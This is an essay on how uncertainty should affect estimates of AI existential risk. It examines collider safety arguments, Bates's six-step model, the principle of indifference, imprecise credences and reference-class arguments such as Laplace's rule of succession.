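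Ord and colleagues then turned to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where the main worry was black holes. They praised its latest safety analysis for using three independent arguments, each covering the possible failure of the one before, which leaves less room for error than a single argument does. The first was that the black holes ought to decay at once. The second was that if they did not decay, they probably could not lose their electric charge, and the collider's black holes could be more dangerous than those made by cosmic rays only if they lost it. The third was that if they could lose their charge, such black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have consumed stars that astronomers can still see.

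That analysis gave no probability. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1) at a conference in Oxford. Nobody can be that sure that an argument is free of mistakes, so the figure could follow correctly from the physics and still be useless as an estimate of the risk.

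To work out when the collider would be acceptable, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, meaning the number of people who would die multiplied by the chance of the disaster. With 6.5 billion people alive and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed had to be below 0.15%. They thought hardly anybody would claim to know that chance, and that nobody should set it so low without a further argument. They concluded that the collider's safety report should not be treated as final, but did not conclude that the collider was dangerous.

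A critic might object that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that a falling pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that if there is no plausible way for dropping the pencil to destroy the world, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

### Doubt in both directions

In the collider case, doubting the argument raised the estimate, because it was so close to zero that almost any estimate made without the argument would be higher. Ord and colleagues note that doubting an argument for an extremely high probability lowers the estimate instead.

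Both effects appear in the dispute about AI. Suppose the fallback is 5%. Someone reads an argument for a 90% chance of catastrophe and thinks there is an even chance that it is sound. Their credence should be half of 90% plus half of 5%, or 47.5%. Someone else reads an argument for a 0.1% chance and is 90% sure that it is sound. Their credence should be nine tenths of 0.1% plus one tenth of 5%, or about 0.6%, which is six times the argument's figure. The table shows the results for other fallbacks.

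| Fallback | 90% estimate, trusted at 50% | 0.1% estimate, trusted at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 45.5% | 0.19% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 70% | 5.1% |

Doubt about an argument for doom moves a person's credence in doom towards their fallback, the credence they would have without that argument. The fallback is zero only for someone who thinks that AI would certainly be safe if the argument were wrong. People often overlook this and treat a flaw in the argument as proof of safety.

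The first column shows how much doubt it takes to get from a frightening argument to a low credence. Even with a fallback of zero, a reader who wants to end up at 1% must be about 99% sure that the 90% argument is unsound. That may be reasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares's case, for instance, depends on disputed claims about what training does to an AI's goals, and a critic may think those claims are false. But a critic needs reasons to be that confident, beyond the general difficulty of predicting the future.

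The second column is just as awkward for a confident optimist. With a fallback of 5%, more than four fifths of the final 0.6% comes from the one-in-ten chance that the reassuring argument is wrong. Cutting the argument's estimate from 0.1% to one in a million would only lower the total to about 0.5%. An optimist would do better to find a second, independent argument, as the physicists did for black holes, or to give a reason for a lower fallback.

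### Six uncertain steps

There is a more sophisticated argument that uncertainty lowers the risk. A catastrophe may require several things to go wrong in turn. If nobody knows how likely each one is, there is a good chance that at least one is very unlikely, which would make the whole sequence unlikely.

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, developed this idea in 2022 in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for an essay contest run by a philanthropic fund. Bates adapted a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which has six steps if we assume that AGI exists: (1) people have strong incentives to use it; (2) aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive; (3) nobody deliberately orders the AI to cause a catastrophe (Bates was asking only about AI that gets out of control); (4) the AI gains the means to do great damage; (5) it permanently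 disempowers nearly everyone; and (6) this amounts to an existential catastrophe. Bates asked people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, given the ones before, and got 42 responses. The average answers ranged from 57% for the fifth step to 97% for the first, and multiplying the six averages gave 18.7%.

Bates thought that this multiplication hid the disagreement among the respondents. A computer therefore picked one person's answer at random for the first step, another for the second and so on, multiplied the six, and repeated the process 5,000 times. Each result stood for a world we might be living in. In about half of them the risk was below 3%, and the geometric mean of the results was only 1.6%. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. For 5,000 numbers it is the 5,000th root.)

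Bates explains that the figures are low because high and low answers don't cancel out when you multiply them. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%. If the sixth answer is 100%, the highest possible, the product is still about 1%.

This is correct, but it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely overall. Suppose there are two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four combinations give total risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The risk is below 10% in three of the four, so we probably live in a low-risk world, as Bates says. But the 81% case raises the average to 25%, which is the same risk you get by giving each step a probability of 50% and multiplying.

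Bates knew that some of the simulated worlds were very dangerous. In about 5% of them, the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%.

### Which average to use

Suppose next that the same unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, makes both steps likely or both unlikely. Then the mixed cases disappear, and the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 81%. The geometric mean of these is 9% (the square root of 0.01 × 0.81), and the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 41%.

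For a single choice, the relevant figure is 41%. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two woods a jar of mushrooms comes from. In one wood 1% of the mushrooms are poisonous, and in the other 81% are. If 200 people each eat one mushroom, each from a separate jar, about 100 will have jars from the first wood, and about 1 of them will get a poisonous mushroom. About 81 of the 100 with jars from the second wood will get one too. The total is about 82 people in 200, or 41%. An insurer who relied on the 9% figure and charged each person $9 for $100 of cover would pay out an average of $41 per person.

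The geometric mean can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For the chances that a mushroom is safe, 99% and 19%, it gives 43%. Adding the 9% chance that it is poisonous makes only 52%, although every mushroom is either poisonous or safe. Bates avoided this problem by averaging odds and converting the result back into a probability. In the mushroom example, that method gives a 17% chance of poison, which leaves 83% for safety but is still far below the rate at which people would be poisoned.

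Several readers made this objection when Bates posted the essay online. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 simulated risks was 9.65%, six times the headline figure. At one reader's request, Bates also took the arithmetic mean of the answers to each of the six questions and multiplied the six means, without a simulation. The result was 9.74%, and Bates attributed the small difference to missing answers. Simulating the uncertainty spread the risk unevenly among the worlds without changing its average.

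Bates replied that neither average was clearly right and that the whole distribution mattered more than any summary of it. The geometric mean of odds has some merit when the numbers are opinions. Many forecasters use it to combine the views of people who have each weighed all the evidence, and it has scored well in practice. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary average. In one of its examples, a person hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. The ordinary average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If one expert is right and the other wrong, the case is the same as the two woods, and 5.5% is the better answer. If both are partly right, 3.2% may be better. But Bates described the simulated results as worlds we might live in, with a certain chance of being in each, and the ordinary average is correct for those.

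Bates also acknowledged that the method fails if the steps are correlated. In the two-step example, correlation raised the overall chance from 25% to 41%. Picking a different respondent for each step removes any correlation, because one person's pessimism about alignment no longer carries over to the step about containing the AI. A few very low answers also greatly reduced the estimate. When Bates discarded outliers, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

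The conclusion that low-risk worlds are more common also depends on describing catastrophe as the outcome that needs everything to go one way. Suppose instead that *survival* needs two things to go right, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The chance of survival is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, so the risk of catastrophe is above 90% in three worlds out of four. The uncertainty about each step is the same as before, but a high-risk world is now more likely than not. Which description fits better depends on facts about AI. Bates found only one worked-out model to use and named this as a limitation.

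Uncertainty about a risk can improve the odds of long-term survival in one situation, when the danger recurs every year. Someone who is certain that the annual risk is 41% should put their chance of surviving ten years at about 0.5%. Someone who thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 1% or 81%, and the same every year, should put it at about 45%, because they would probably survive ten years if the risk were 1%. The first year's risk is 41% in both cases.

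None of this undermines Bates's practical advice to find out which kind of world we are in. Giving up much of the economic benefit of AI might be worthwhile in a dangerous world but would be a waste in a safe one. Bates also took the 1.6% seriously. The essay compares it to donating bone marrow to a stranger at a 1.6% risk of death, which would make most people think hard before agreeing.

### Starting low and starting high

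All these calculations need a starting number, whether a prior or a fallback, and we can't get one from the experts' inability to predict. Alexander proposed on Astral Codex Ten that total uncertainty about a statement means a credence of 50%, and that anyone who gives another figure must make a specific case for it. His example was a nonsense question, whether "bloxors" are "greeblic". The rule works for a statement we know nothing about, but it is hard to apply to a complicated event.

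Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, concludes that the possibility of safeguards nobody has thought of leaves no sensible basis for putting a number, or even a range, on the chance of doom. The paper starts from a model in which humanity survives if any one of four safeguards holds: technical limits on AI, a ban on developing it, alignment, or human oversight. Someone with no information might give each safeguard a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones have failed. The chance of doom is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. But some methods of oversight would themselves use aligned AI, and those are useless if alignment has failed. Allowing for this raises the figure to 9.4%, and a similar adjustment for the ban raises it to 10.4%. Adding one layer for unknown safeguards, again at 50%, cuts the original 6.25% to 3.1%. If that layer contains four separate safeguards, the figure is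 0.39%.

In practice, people base their initial probability of disaster on whatever AI most reminds them of. Those who see another new technology, or another prophecy of the end of the world, start low and expect worried people to persuade them to go higher, though which past cases should count is itself disputed. Others see the creation of something more capable than its makers, which they consider dangerous unless somebody can show otherwise. They may ask how the world would look different if AI were *not* going to kill everyone, which makes sense only if they start with a high probability and are waiting for evidence to lower it.

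Two people who start with different probabilities can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose they learn something that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The person who started at 0.1% moves to about 1%, and the person who started at 50% moves to about 91%. Two more independent and equally strong pieces of evidence would bring them to about 50% and 99.9%, and with enough such evidence they would agree. But evidence that strong is scarce when nobody can predict the outcome. Most of what people learn about AI is only slightly more likely under one outcome than the other, so their probabilities stay close to where they started.

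The lack of good evidence may also explain why AI worries people more than better-understood dangers do. Someone with a credence of 10% might think that a clear analysis would have a nine-in-ten chance of lowering it to 1% and a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 91%. This is consistent, because the two outcomes average to 10%. The person thinks the analysis would probably make them less worried, but that gives them no reason to be less worried now. Such an analysis exists for asteroids, and Ord and colleagues cite an expert estimate of roughly one in a billion for the chance of a large impact in a given year. Nobody has been able to produce a comparable analysis for AI.

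## Counting possible futures

People can also reach a low starting probability by counting possible futures. They reason that the future could go in many ways and disaster is only one of them, so disaster is unlikely. This makes ignorance look reassuring, because the less people know about the future, the more possibilities they can list.

Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution, "All the possibilities are distant, I cannot stress that enough," but he did not count them. Alexander's second guess at Cowen's missing premise was that there are a hundred possibilities and dying is one of them, so the chance of dying is 1%.

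### The starship

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tested this reasoning by imagining that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. He listed possible outcomes. The aliens might be peaceful and want to share their technology. They might be scientists who want to study us, or missionaries who want to convert us. They might buy some uranium for their reactor and leave. They might thrive at 800°F and be on their way to colonize Venus, with no interest in Earth. They might have died long ago, leaving the ship empty. His list left room for dozens more possibilities and ended with the aliens killing all humans.

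If the list has a hundred endings, each is assigned the same probability, and the ship kills everyone in just one of them, the estimated chance of that is 1%. Adding another hundred harmless endings would lower the estimate to 0.5% without making the ship any less dangerous.

Alexander objected that the sum treats all the scenarios as equally specific and equally likely. In one of his scenarios, the aliens' religion obliges them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years, and it is our turn. That could happen, but it is far more detailed than "the aliens want to study us". Every detail is one more thing that has to be true, so the two scenarios shouldn't get the same probability just because each takes up one line.

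Cowen put extinction, a whole class of scenarios, "on a par" with single scenarios. He could reply that he called each specific scenario unlikely without calling them equally likely, but that would not justify the comparison.

### Many small chances

Suppose there are forty ways in which AI could kill everyone, each with a probability of 0.5%, and at most one of them can happen. Each is a distant possibility, but the chance that one of them happens is 40 × 0.5%, or 20%. The remaining 80% might consist of 160 good scenarios at 0.5% each, so each good scenario would be a distant possibility too.

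The same is true of a 100-year-old man. Nobody can predict the day or cause of his death, and each combination of day and cause is very unlikely, but he will almost certainly die within fifteen years.

The probabilities add up to 20% only if the scenarios don't overlap. When nobody knows how two events are related, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) puts the chance that at least one happens between the larger of their probabilities and the sum of the two. For the forty scenarios, those limits are 0.5% and 20%. If the scenarios were independent, the figure would be about 18%. But if each scenario specifies a different cause for the last human death, no two can happen together, and the total is 20%.

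A worrier can misuse this sum, just as an optimist can misuse the list of a hundred endings. If the 0.5% is just a small number the worrier gave to every scenario they knew nothing about, they can reach any total they like by listing more scenarios. In *Cosmic Confusions*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2010) calls this mistake the "inductive disjunctive fallacy". People who make it have no evidence either way about each of many possibilities, but conclude that they have strong evidence that one of them is true.

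Norton's book *The Material Theory of Induction* gives an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who asked why there is anything at all. Only one possible world contains nothing, but infinitely many contain something. If we spread probability roughly evenly over all of them, the chance that nothing exists is zero. Norton objects that nobody could learn so much from so little. The starship argument has the same form, since it turns a total lack of evidence about ninety-nine harmless endings into 99% confidence that the ship is harmless.

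A low probability can reflect strong evidence against something or no evidence about it, and Norton thinks people confuse the two. He imagines two theories with other universes that have different physical constants. In the first, a random process scatters a constant's values widely, so there is good evidence that the value in any given universe lies outside any particular narrow range. In the second, nobody has any indication of what the values are. Many people would give the narrow range a low probability in both cases, but in the second they would be claiming, without evidence, to be almost certain that the value lies outside it. Cowen's use of "distant" is open to the same objection.

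### Where to draw the lines

Anyone who gives every scenario an equal share of the probability still has to decide what counts as one scenario. A partition divides all the possible outcomes into a list that has no overlaps and leaves nothing out. Suppose a partition of the starship's possible endings has nine good scenarios and one bad one. Equal shares then give a 10% chance of disaster. Dividing the outcomes differently changes that figure, even though the astronomers have learned nothing new. If we replace "the aliens kill everyone" with five scenarios (they want the planet, they carry a disease, their engines burn off the atmosphere, they retaliate after someone fires a missile at them, or they regard us as a future threat), five of the fourteen scenarios are bad, and the chance of disaster is about 36%. If we instead keep the one bad scenario and split each of the nine good ones into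 ten, the chance is 1 in 91, or about 1%.

The essay *On Having No Clue* points out that there is no easy way to choose a partition. The natural defence of a partition is that its items are about equally likely, but this already requires an opinion about how likely they are. Assigning equal probabilities was supposed to be for people who have no such opinion.

A commenter on the essay replied that learning that a possibility splits in two is information. If a coin comes up heads and someone then tosses it again, "heads, heads" and "heads, tails" should share the probability of heads and get 25% each. If a screen plays three videos in an unknown order, one showing tails and the others showing those two sequences, it is reasonable to give each a third. The commenter is right, but only a person who knows whether they are watching tosses or videos can use this, and the starship example doesn't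 include that kind of information.

Another commenter suggested giving comparable probabilities to scenarios of comparable complexity. This would handle the gingerbread cookies example, but it helps less with AI, because a short phrase can stand for something very complicated. If shorter descriptions got higher probabilities, Cowen's one-word description of destruction, "boom!", would be a reason to expect destruction.

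### The 50% rule

Alexander's own rule avoids long lists of possibilities by assigning 50% to any statement about which someone is totally uncertain. The *principle of indifference* gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to rank, and Alexander's rule applies it to just two, that the statement is true and that it is false.

John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference in 1921, but the idea comes from gambling. Two dice can land in 36 ways, six of which make seven and one of which makes two, so a seven is six times as likely as a two. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace extended this kind of counting to any set of cases about which we are equally undecided. Norton's *Problems for Probability* argues that this extension left out the physical reason for treating the cases as equally likely. Gamblers can expect each of the 36 cases equally often because dice are symmetrical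 and players throw them hard, but people who are merely undecided have no such reason.

Norton takes his simplest example of the problem from Keynes. If you know nothing about the colour of a book's cover, you have no more reason to think it is red than to think it isn't, so the probability that it is red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives black and blue a probability of 1/2 each. But a cover of one colour can't be two of these at once, so the probability that it is one of the three is the sum of these probabilities, 3/2, and no probability can be higher than 1.

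The same thing happens with three statements about AI: it will kill everyone, it will leave people alive under a permanent dictatorship, and it will leave people alive, free and much richer. At most one of them can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. A person with no idea how AI will go is totally uncertain about each, and if they follow Alexander's rule they will give each one 50%, for a total of 150%.

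Alexander apparently answered this in a later post for subscribers only. According to a participant in *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024), a thread on the forum The Motte, he said that one should be neutral only about elementary statements, not compound ones such as "bloxors are greeblic and bloxors are grue". Another participant asked how anyone could tell that "bloxors are greeblic" is elementary without knowing what the words mean.

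That participant had a further objection. Suppose there are a hundred bloxors, and you give each a 50% chance of being greeblic. If you treat them like separate coin tosses, the chance that 70 or more are greeblic is only about 0.004%, so you are almost certain that fewer than 70 are greeblic despite knowing nothing about bloxors. You can avoid this by being neutral about the *number* of greeblic bloxors instead, giving each number from 0 to 100 a probability of 1 in 101. Any one bloxor still has a 50% chance, but the chance of 70 or more rises to about 31%. Knowing nothing about bloxors gives you no reason to choose one kind of neutrality over the other.

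Because the 50% rule is restricted to elementary statements, it has little use in predictions about AI. "AI will cause human extinction" is hardly elementary, since it is true only if several other things are true. Assigning 50% to each of Grossi's four safeguards gave a 6.25% chance of doom, so someone who is neutral about each safeguard can't also be neutral about doom.

### Looking for the finest list

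Dividing the possibilities as finely as possible and then giving each an equal share works in some cases but not all. It works for two tossed coins. If the list is "no heads, one head, two heads", equal shares give each item a third, which is wrong because there are two ways to get one head. The finer list has four items at a quarter each. Norton points out that this list is correct because of how people toss coins. If the two coins are lying in a collector's display case, the collector probably wants to show both sides, so one head is close to certain.

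In many cases there is no finest list. You can always divide a range of colours again, for example. In other cases there are two equally good ways to divide the possibilities. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton 2008) adapts a famous example from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A glass holds water and wine, and all you know is that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If you spread your probability evenly over that range, two thirds of it falls between 1 and 2, so there is a two-thirds chance that the glass holds more water than wine. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2. If you spread your probability evenly over that ratio instead, there is a two-thirds chance that the glass holds more wine than water. The two descriptions differ only in that "water" and "wine" have swapped places, so there is no reason to prefer one of them.

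*The Principles of Probability* (2025) notes that the principle of indifference has no rigorous formulation in standard probability theory, so the theory provides no way to tell valid uses of the principle from invalid ones. The book gives a precise version within a separate system of inductive logic.

The only part of Alexander's rule that still holds is its challenge to Cowen. Anyone who gives a probability of extinction needs to justify it, whether it is 50% or some other number. Alexander didn't use the rule for his own estimate of 33%, which he said came from having thought about the question a lot.

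### No number at all

Most philosophers blame these contradictions on the principle of indifference. Norton thinks the principle is nearly a platitude, because someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should treat them alike. He blames the assumption that treating them alike means giving them equal *probabilities*, and concludes that no probabilities can represent complete ignorance.

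Norton's argument needs only two premises. First, someone who knows nothing about a statement should believe it exactly as much as its opposite. Second, nobody should believe a statement more than something that follows from it. "AI will kill everyone" follows from "AI will kill everyone with a disease", so a person should believe the first statement at least as much as the second. The opposites follow in the other direction, because if AI will not kill everyone, it will not kill everyone with a disease. The person should therefore believe "AI will not kill everyone with a disease" at least as much as "AI will not kill everyone". If they know nothing about either statement, they should believe each as much as its opposite, so they should also believe "AI will kill everyone with a disease" at least as much as "AI will kill everyone". This means they should believe the two equally. Norton extends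 the argument to every statement that logic alone neither proves nor disproves, and all of them get a single value, which he calls *I* for ignorance.

*I* can't be a probability. If two exclusive statements each have probability *I*, the probability that either is true is 2*I*, but Norton's argument requires that to be *I* as well. The only number equal to its own double is zero, and if a statement has probability zero, its opposite has probability 1.

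Norton gives an example in which evidence doesn't correct arbitrary starting probabilities. Many people who use Bayes' rule would say that the choice of starting probabilities doesn't matter, as long as it is reasonable, because evidence will correct it. In Norton's example, a quantity has infinitely many possible values and you know nothing about it, so you spread your probability arbitrarily. The 135th value happens to get 0.00095 and the 136th gets 0.00005. Evidence then rules out every other value. By Bayes' rule you should now be 95% sure of the 135th, entirely because of how you arbitrarily spread your probability at the start.

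On Norton's view, a person who is completely ignorant about how AI will go should have the same attitude to extinction, to survival, and to any more detailed story about either, so they shouldn't call extinction unlikely or a toss-up. A person in this state can't use Bayes' rule to learn from evidence or say what odds they would accept on anything. Norton grants that people may wonder what use this account of ignorance is, and his own examples of where it applies come from physics. He accepts ordinary probabilities wherever background facts support them. Few people are completely ignorant about AI, so his argument mainly limits what they can infer from the part they don't know.

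### A range of numbers

A less drastic option is an imprecise credence, which represents a belief by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it as a committee inside a person's head whose members each have a precise opinion. If you have watched a coin land heads on about half of a hundred tosses, every member puts the chance of heads at 50%. If you know nothing about how a coin is weighted, the members' answers range from 0 to 100%. A single probability would be 50% in both cases, which would hide how much evidence supports it.

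Defenders of single probabilities answer that the difference shows up when new evidence arrives. In an example from the thread on The Motte, an adviser tells you that the next toss of a coin has a 66% chance of being heads, and it lands tails. If the adviser then lowers the figure to 50%, it rested on very little evidence, but if the adviser lowers it only to 65%, it rested on many tosses. Similarly, two people could both give AI catastrophe a 10% probability, with only one of them ready to change their mind after a single news story.

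*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would have an exact probability even in situations where any single number would seem silly. In one example, a stranger comes up to you in the street and pulls from a bag a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There is no obvious way to divide up the possibilities for the next object, and no particular reason to be 50% confident that it will be toothpaste. Elga bases the argument on how people with imprecise credences would bet.

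A drawback of the widest possible range is that no amount of evidence can narrow it. Suppose someone's credence in catastrophe covers everything between 0 and 100%, and they learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Every credence in the range rises, but some began so close to zero that they are still close to zero, so the range still covers everything. With a range of 1% to 50%, the same evidence would move them to between 9% and 91%. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that this inertia is no problem for a large class of imprecise credences. But a person who starts at 1% to 50% has already ruled out many credences and needs a reason for doing so.

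On this view, someone with no idea how AI will go has a range of probabilities for doom that includes both Cowen's "distant" possibility and near-certainty, so they can't reassure anybody by citing only the low end.

### White's defence of indifference

The philosopher Roger White thinks people gave up on the principle of indifference too soon. His 2010 paper *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* ("mushy" means imprecise) discusses a square whose sides are somewhere between 0 and 2 feet long. You seem to have no reason to think the sides are shorter than 1 foot rather than longer, so each possibility gets a probability of 1/2. You also seem to have no reason to favour any of four ranges for the area (0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 square feet), so each range gets 1/4. But the sides are shorter than 1 foot exactly when the area is less than 1 square foot, so the same possibility gets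 a probability of both 1/2 and 1/4.

White points out that the problem arises before any probabilities are assigned. If your evidence supports "under 1 square foot" and "1 to 2" equally well, and also supports "under 1" and "1 to 4" equally well, then it must support "1 to 2" and "1 to 4" equally well. He finds that absurd, because the wider range includes the narrower one and a lot more. So at least one of the original judgements of equal support must have been false, and the principle isn't to blame for what follows from it.

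Norton accepts the conclusion that White finds absurd, that a completely ignorant person has equal support for a possibility and for a wider one that includes it. White's position seems closer to how people think about squares, since hardly anyone would bet on "1 to 2" at the same odds as "1 to 4". One could also disagree with both, because having no reason to favour either of two possibilities may just mean that you can't compare them, not that you find them equal. Norton describes a version of this view by the philosopher Benjamin Eva. It blocks White's argument, which chains together comparisons that, on this view, you never made.

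White also attacked imprecise credences. Suppose you have no clue whether bloxors are greeblic, but a friend knows. The friend paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes "greeblic" on one side and "not greeblic" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You toss the coin and it lands with "greeblic" facing up. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if bloxors are greeblic, so you must be equally confident of both. Before the toss, your credence in heads was 50%, and your credence in "greeblic" supposedly covered everything from 0 to 100%, so one of them has to change. It would be odd if tossing a coin gave you evidence about bloxors. It would also be odd if your credence in heads became imprecise, especially since the same thing would have happened if the coin had landed the other way up. White concludes that your credence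 in "greeblic" should have been 50% all along.

Defenders of imprecise credences usually accept that the credence in heads spreads out, an effect they call dilation. They say the toss has tied the coin to a question you know nothing about, so it is no longer an ordinary fair coin from your point of view. Others reject White's defence of indifference itself, as *Impermissive Bayesianism* does.

If White is right, a person with no idea how AI will go should still have a definite credence in extinction, and it should be 50% if their evidence for and against extinction is equally strong. But his treatment of the square shows that they can't assume the evidence is balanced just because they can't think of a reason on either side. If they assumed this about extinction, dictatorship and prosperity, each would get 50% and the total would again be 150%. At least one of these assumptions must be wrong,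 and they would have to look at what they know about AI to find out which.

None of these views justifies calling a possibility distant because nobody knows what will happen. Only White's can lead to a probability of 50%, and only for someone who has compared the evidence on both sides and found it equal. Either conclusion needs support from something people do know, so Cowen's appeal to printing and fire matters more to his case than his remark about distant possibilities.

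## Falling back on the record of past technologies

Cowen's best evidence for calm is that humanity has survived fire, printing, coal and even hydrogen bombs. Alexander first guessed that Cowen's missing premise was a version of this argument, in which the base rate of technologies destroying humanity is very low and nobody can have a strong enough argument to depart from it when so much is uncertain.

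In this argument, the reassurance comes from the record of past technologies, and uncertainty about AI only explains why no other evidence outweighs that record. People sensibly reason this way about many unpredictable things. An insurer who knows only that a driver is forty sets the premium by the average cost of insuring forty-year-olds.

Humanity has survived technologies that nobody understood at the time, technologies that terrified experts, and weapons designed to kill as many people as possible. A plausible explanation is that people are very hard to wipe out, because they live on every continent and in almost every climate, and they usually change course when something starts to hurt them. Anyone who expects AI to kill everyone should be able to say what would be different this time.

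### One in 102

Laplace's *rule of succession* turns a record like this into a probability. If something has happened in s out of n past cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is

> (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander supposed that there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next one will is then (0 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2), or about 1%.

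We can derive this by imagining a line from 0 to 1 with a mark at the true share of inventions that kill everyone. Nobody knows where the mark is, so we assume every position is equally likely. Each invention lands at a random point on the line and kills everyone if it lands to the left of the mark. The hundred inventions so far have all landed to the right. Together with the mark, they make 101 points, which divide the line into 102 gaps. The next invention is equally likely to land in any of these gaps, and only one is to the left of the mark, so its chance of killing everyone is 1 in 102.

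With no past cases, there would be two gaps, one on each side of the mark, and the chance would be 1/2, which is Alexander's 50% rule. The rule of succession depends on the same principle of indifference, applied to the position of the mark. Someone who already thinks killing everyone is very hard would expect the mark to be near 0 and would put the chance well below 1%. But part of that confidence comes from the explanation for the record, not from counting inventions.

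The count alone can't justify a risk estimate close to zero. The rule puts the risk from the next invention at 0.1% only after 998 harmless ones. Our survival also wouldn't have been surprising if inventions were fairly dangerous. If each one had a 1% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them. At 5% each, the chance would have been only 0.6%, so the record does seem to count against risks that large.

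### Choosing the cases

A *reference class is* the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable to the new one. Alexander proposed a different reference class for AI. About a dozen times, he wrote, a thinking species has given rise to a more intelligent one, as *Australopithecus* did to *Homo habilis* and *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. With twelve cases out of twelve, the rule of succession gives a probability of 13/14, or about 93%, that the same will happen the next time.

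He offered this to show that either side can find a class that suits it, not as his own estimate. Members of the forum LessWrong call this game "reference class tennis". He thought that AI, like the alien starship, had no base rate because nothing like it had happened before. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are far less worried than Alexander, also think there is no suitable class.

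The table shows what the rule gives for several classes that someone might choose.

| Past cases | Number | Ended in extinction | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents granted in the United States | about 12 million | 0 | 1 in 12 million |
| Major inventions since agriculture | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Fire, printing and fossil fuels | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Species with a cleverer successor | 12 | 12 | 93% |

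The class with the most cases isn't necessarily the best. Most patents are for things like improved hinges, which could never have killed everyone, so their harmlessness is no evidence that AI is safe. Keeping only technologies that might have killed everyone leaves nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and perhaps a few others. With so few cases, the rule's estimate mostly reflects the 50% it started from. The 20% for Cowen's three examples is high for the same reason, and he would surely say he had more than three in mind. Some of the cases are also unresolved, such as nuclear weapons, which haven't killed everyone so far but still exist.

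A better way to choose is to ask why the past cases turned out as they did, and whether the same cause is at work in the new one. By early August 1945, millions of bombs had been dropped, and none had destroyed a city by itself. Physicists who knew how the atomic bomb worked could predict what it would do to Hiroshima far better than someone relying on that record, because the new bomb got its energy from fission rather than a chemical reaction.

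Printing presses and steam engines did nothing unless people ran them, and people could stop them. If AI remains like that, it belongs in the same class as past inventions. But if it comes to pursue its own aims, too skilfully for people to stop it, one of the main reasons past technologies turned out well will be missing. The choice between the classes therefore depends largely on whether AI will become like this, which worriers and sceptics were already arguing about.

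Someone who is unsure which class AI belongs to can give some weight to both. A person who is 90% confident that AI will turn out like the inventions, and otherwise accepts Alexander's figure for the species, gets 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 93%, or about 10%. Nearly all of that 10% comes from the species figure, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the 93% is reliable.

### Did cleverer species wipe out their predecessors?

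Alexander gave no evidence that newer human species wiped out older ones, and the claim is shaky. Fossils from Kenya suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same region for about half a million years. In other cases, one species may have gradually changed into the next, leaving no older species to wipe out. The Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans reached Europe, but researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate and the Neanderthals' small numbers contributed. The two groups also had children together, and most people with ancestry outside Africa carry some Neanderthal DNA.

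Mammal species typically last a million years or so. Most of our early relatives would be gone by now whatever their successors did, so their absence is weak evidence that anyone exterminated them. If only one of the twelve cases was really an extermination, the rule gives 2/14, or 14%, and the mixed estimate falls from 10% to a little over 2%.

Chimpanzees and gorillas share a planet with a much cleverer relative and are still alive, which is some evidence that a cleverer species need not exterminate a less clever one. But both are endangered, and whether they survive now depends mostly on what people decide to do. Few people would want to be in the same position with respect to AI.

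Unlike the list of inventions, Alexander's reference class has the advantage of concerning differences in intelligence. Its weaknesses make the 93% useless as an estimate, but they don't show that AI is like a printing press.

### Only survivors keep records

Nobody would have survived to record an invention that killed everyone, so the record of past inventions could not include one. The physicists who studied the risk from particle colliders had to allow for the same bias in their evidence.

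Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a civilization that makes 100 major inventions. If each invention has a 1% chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 366 civilizations survive. If the chance is 5%, about 6 do. Historians in every surviving civilization find that no invention has killed everyone. Because they would find this whatever the risk had been, some people conclude that it is not evidence about the risk.

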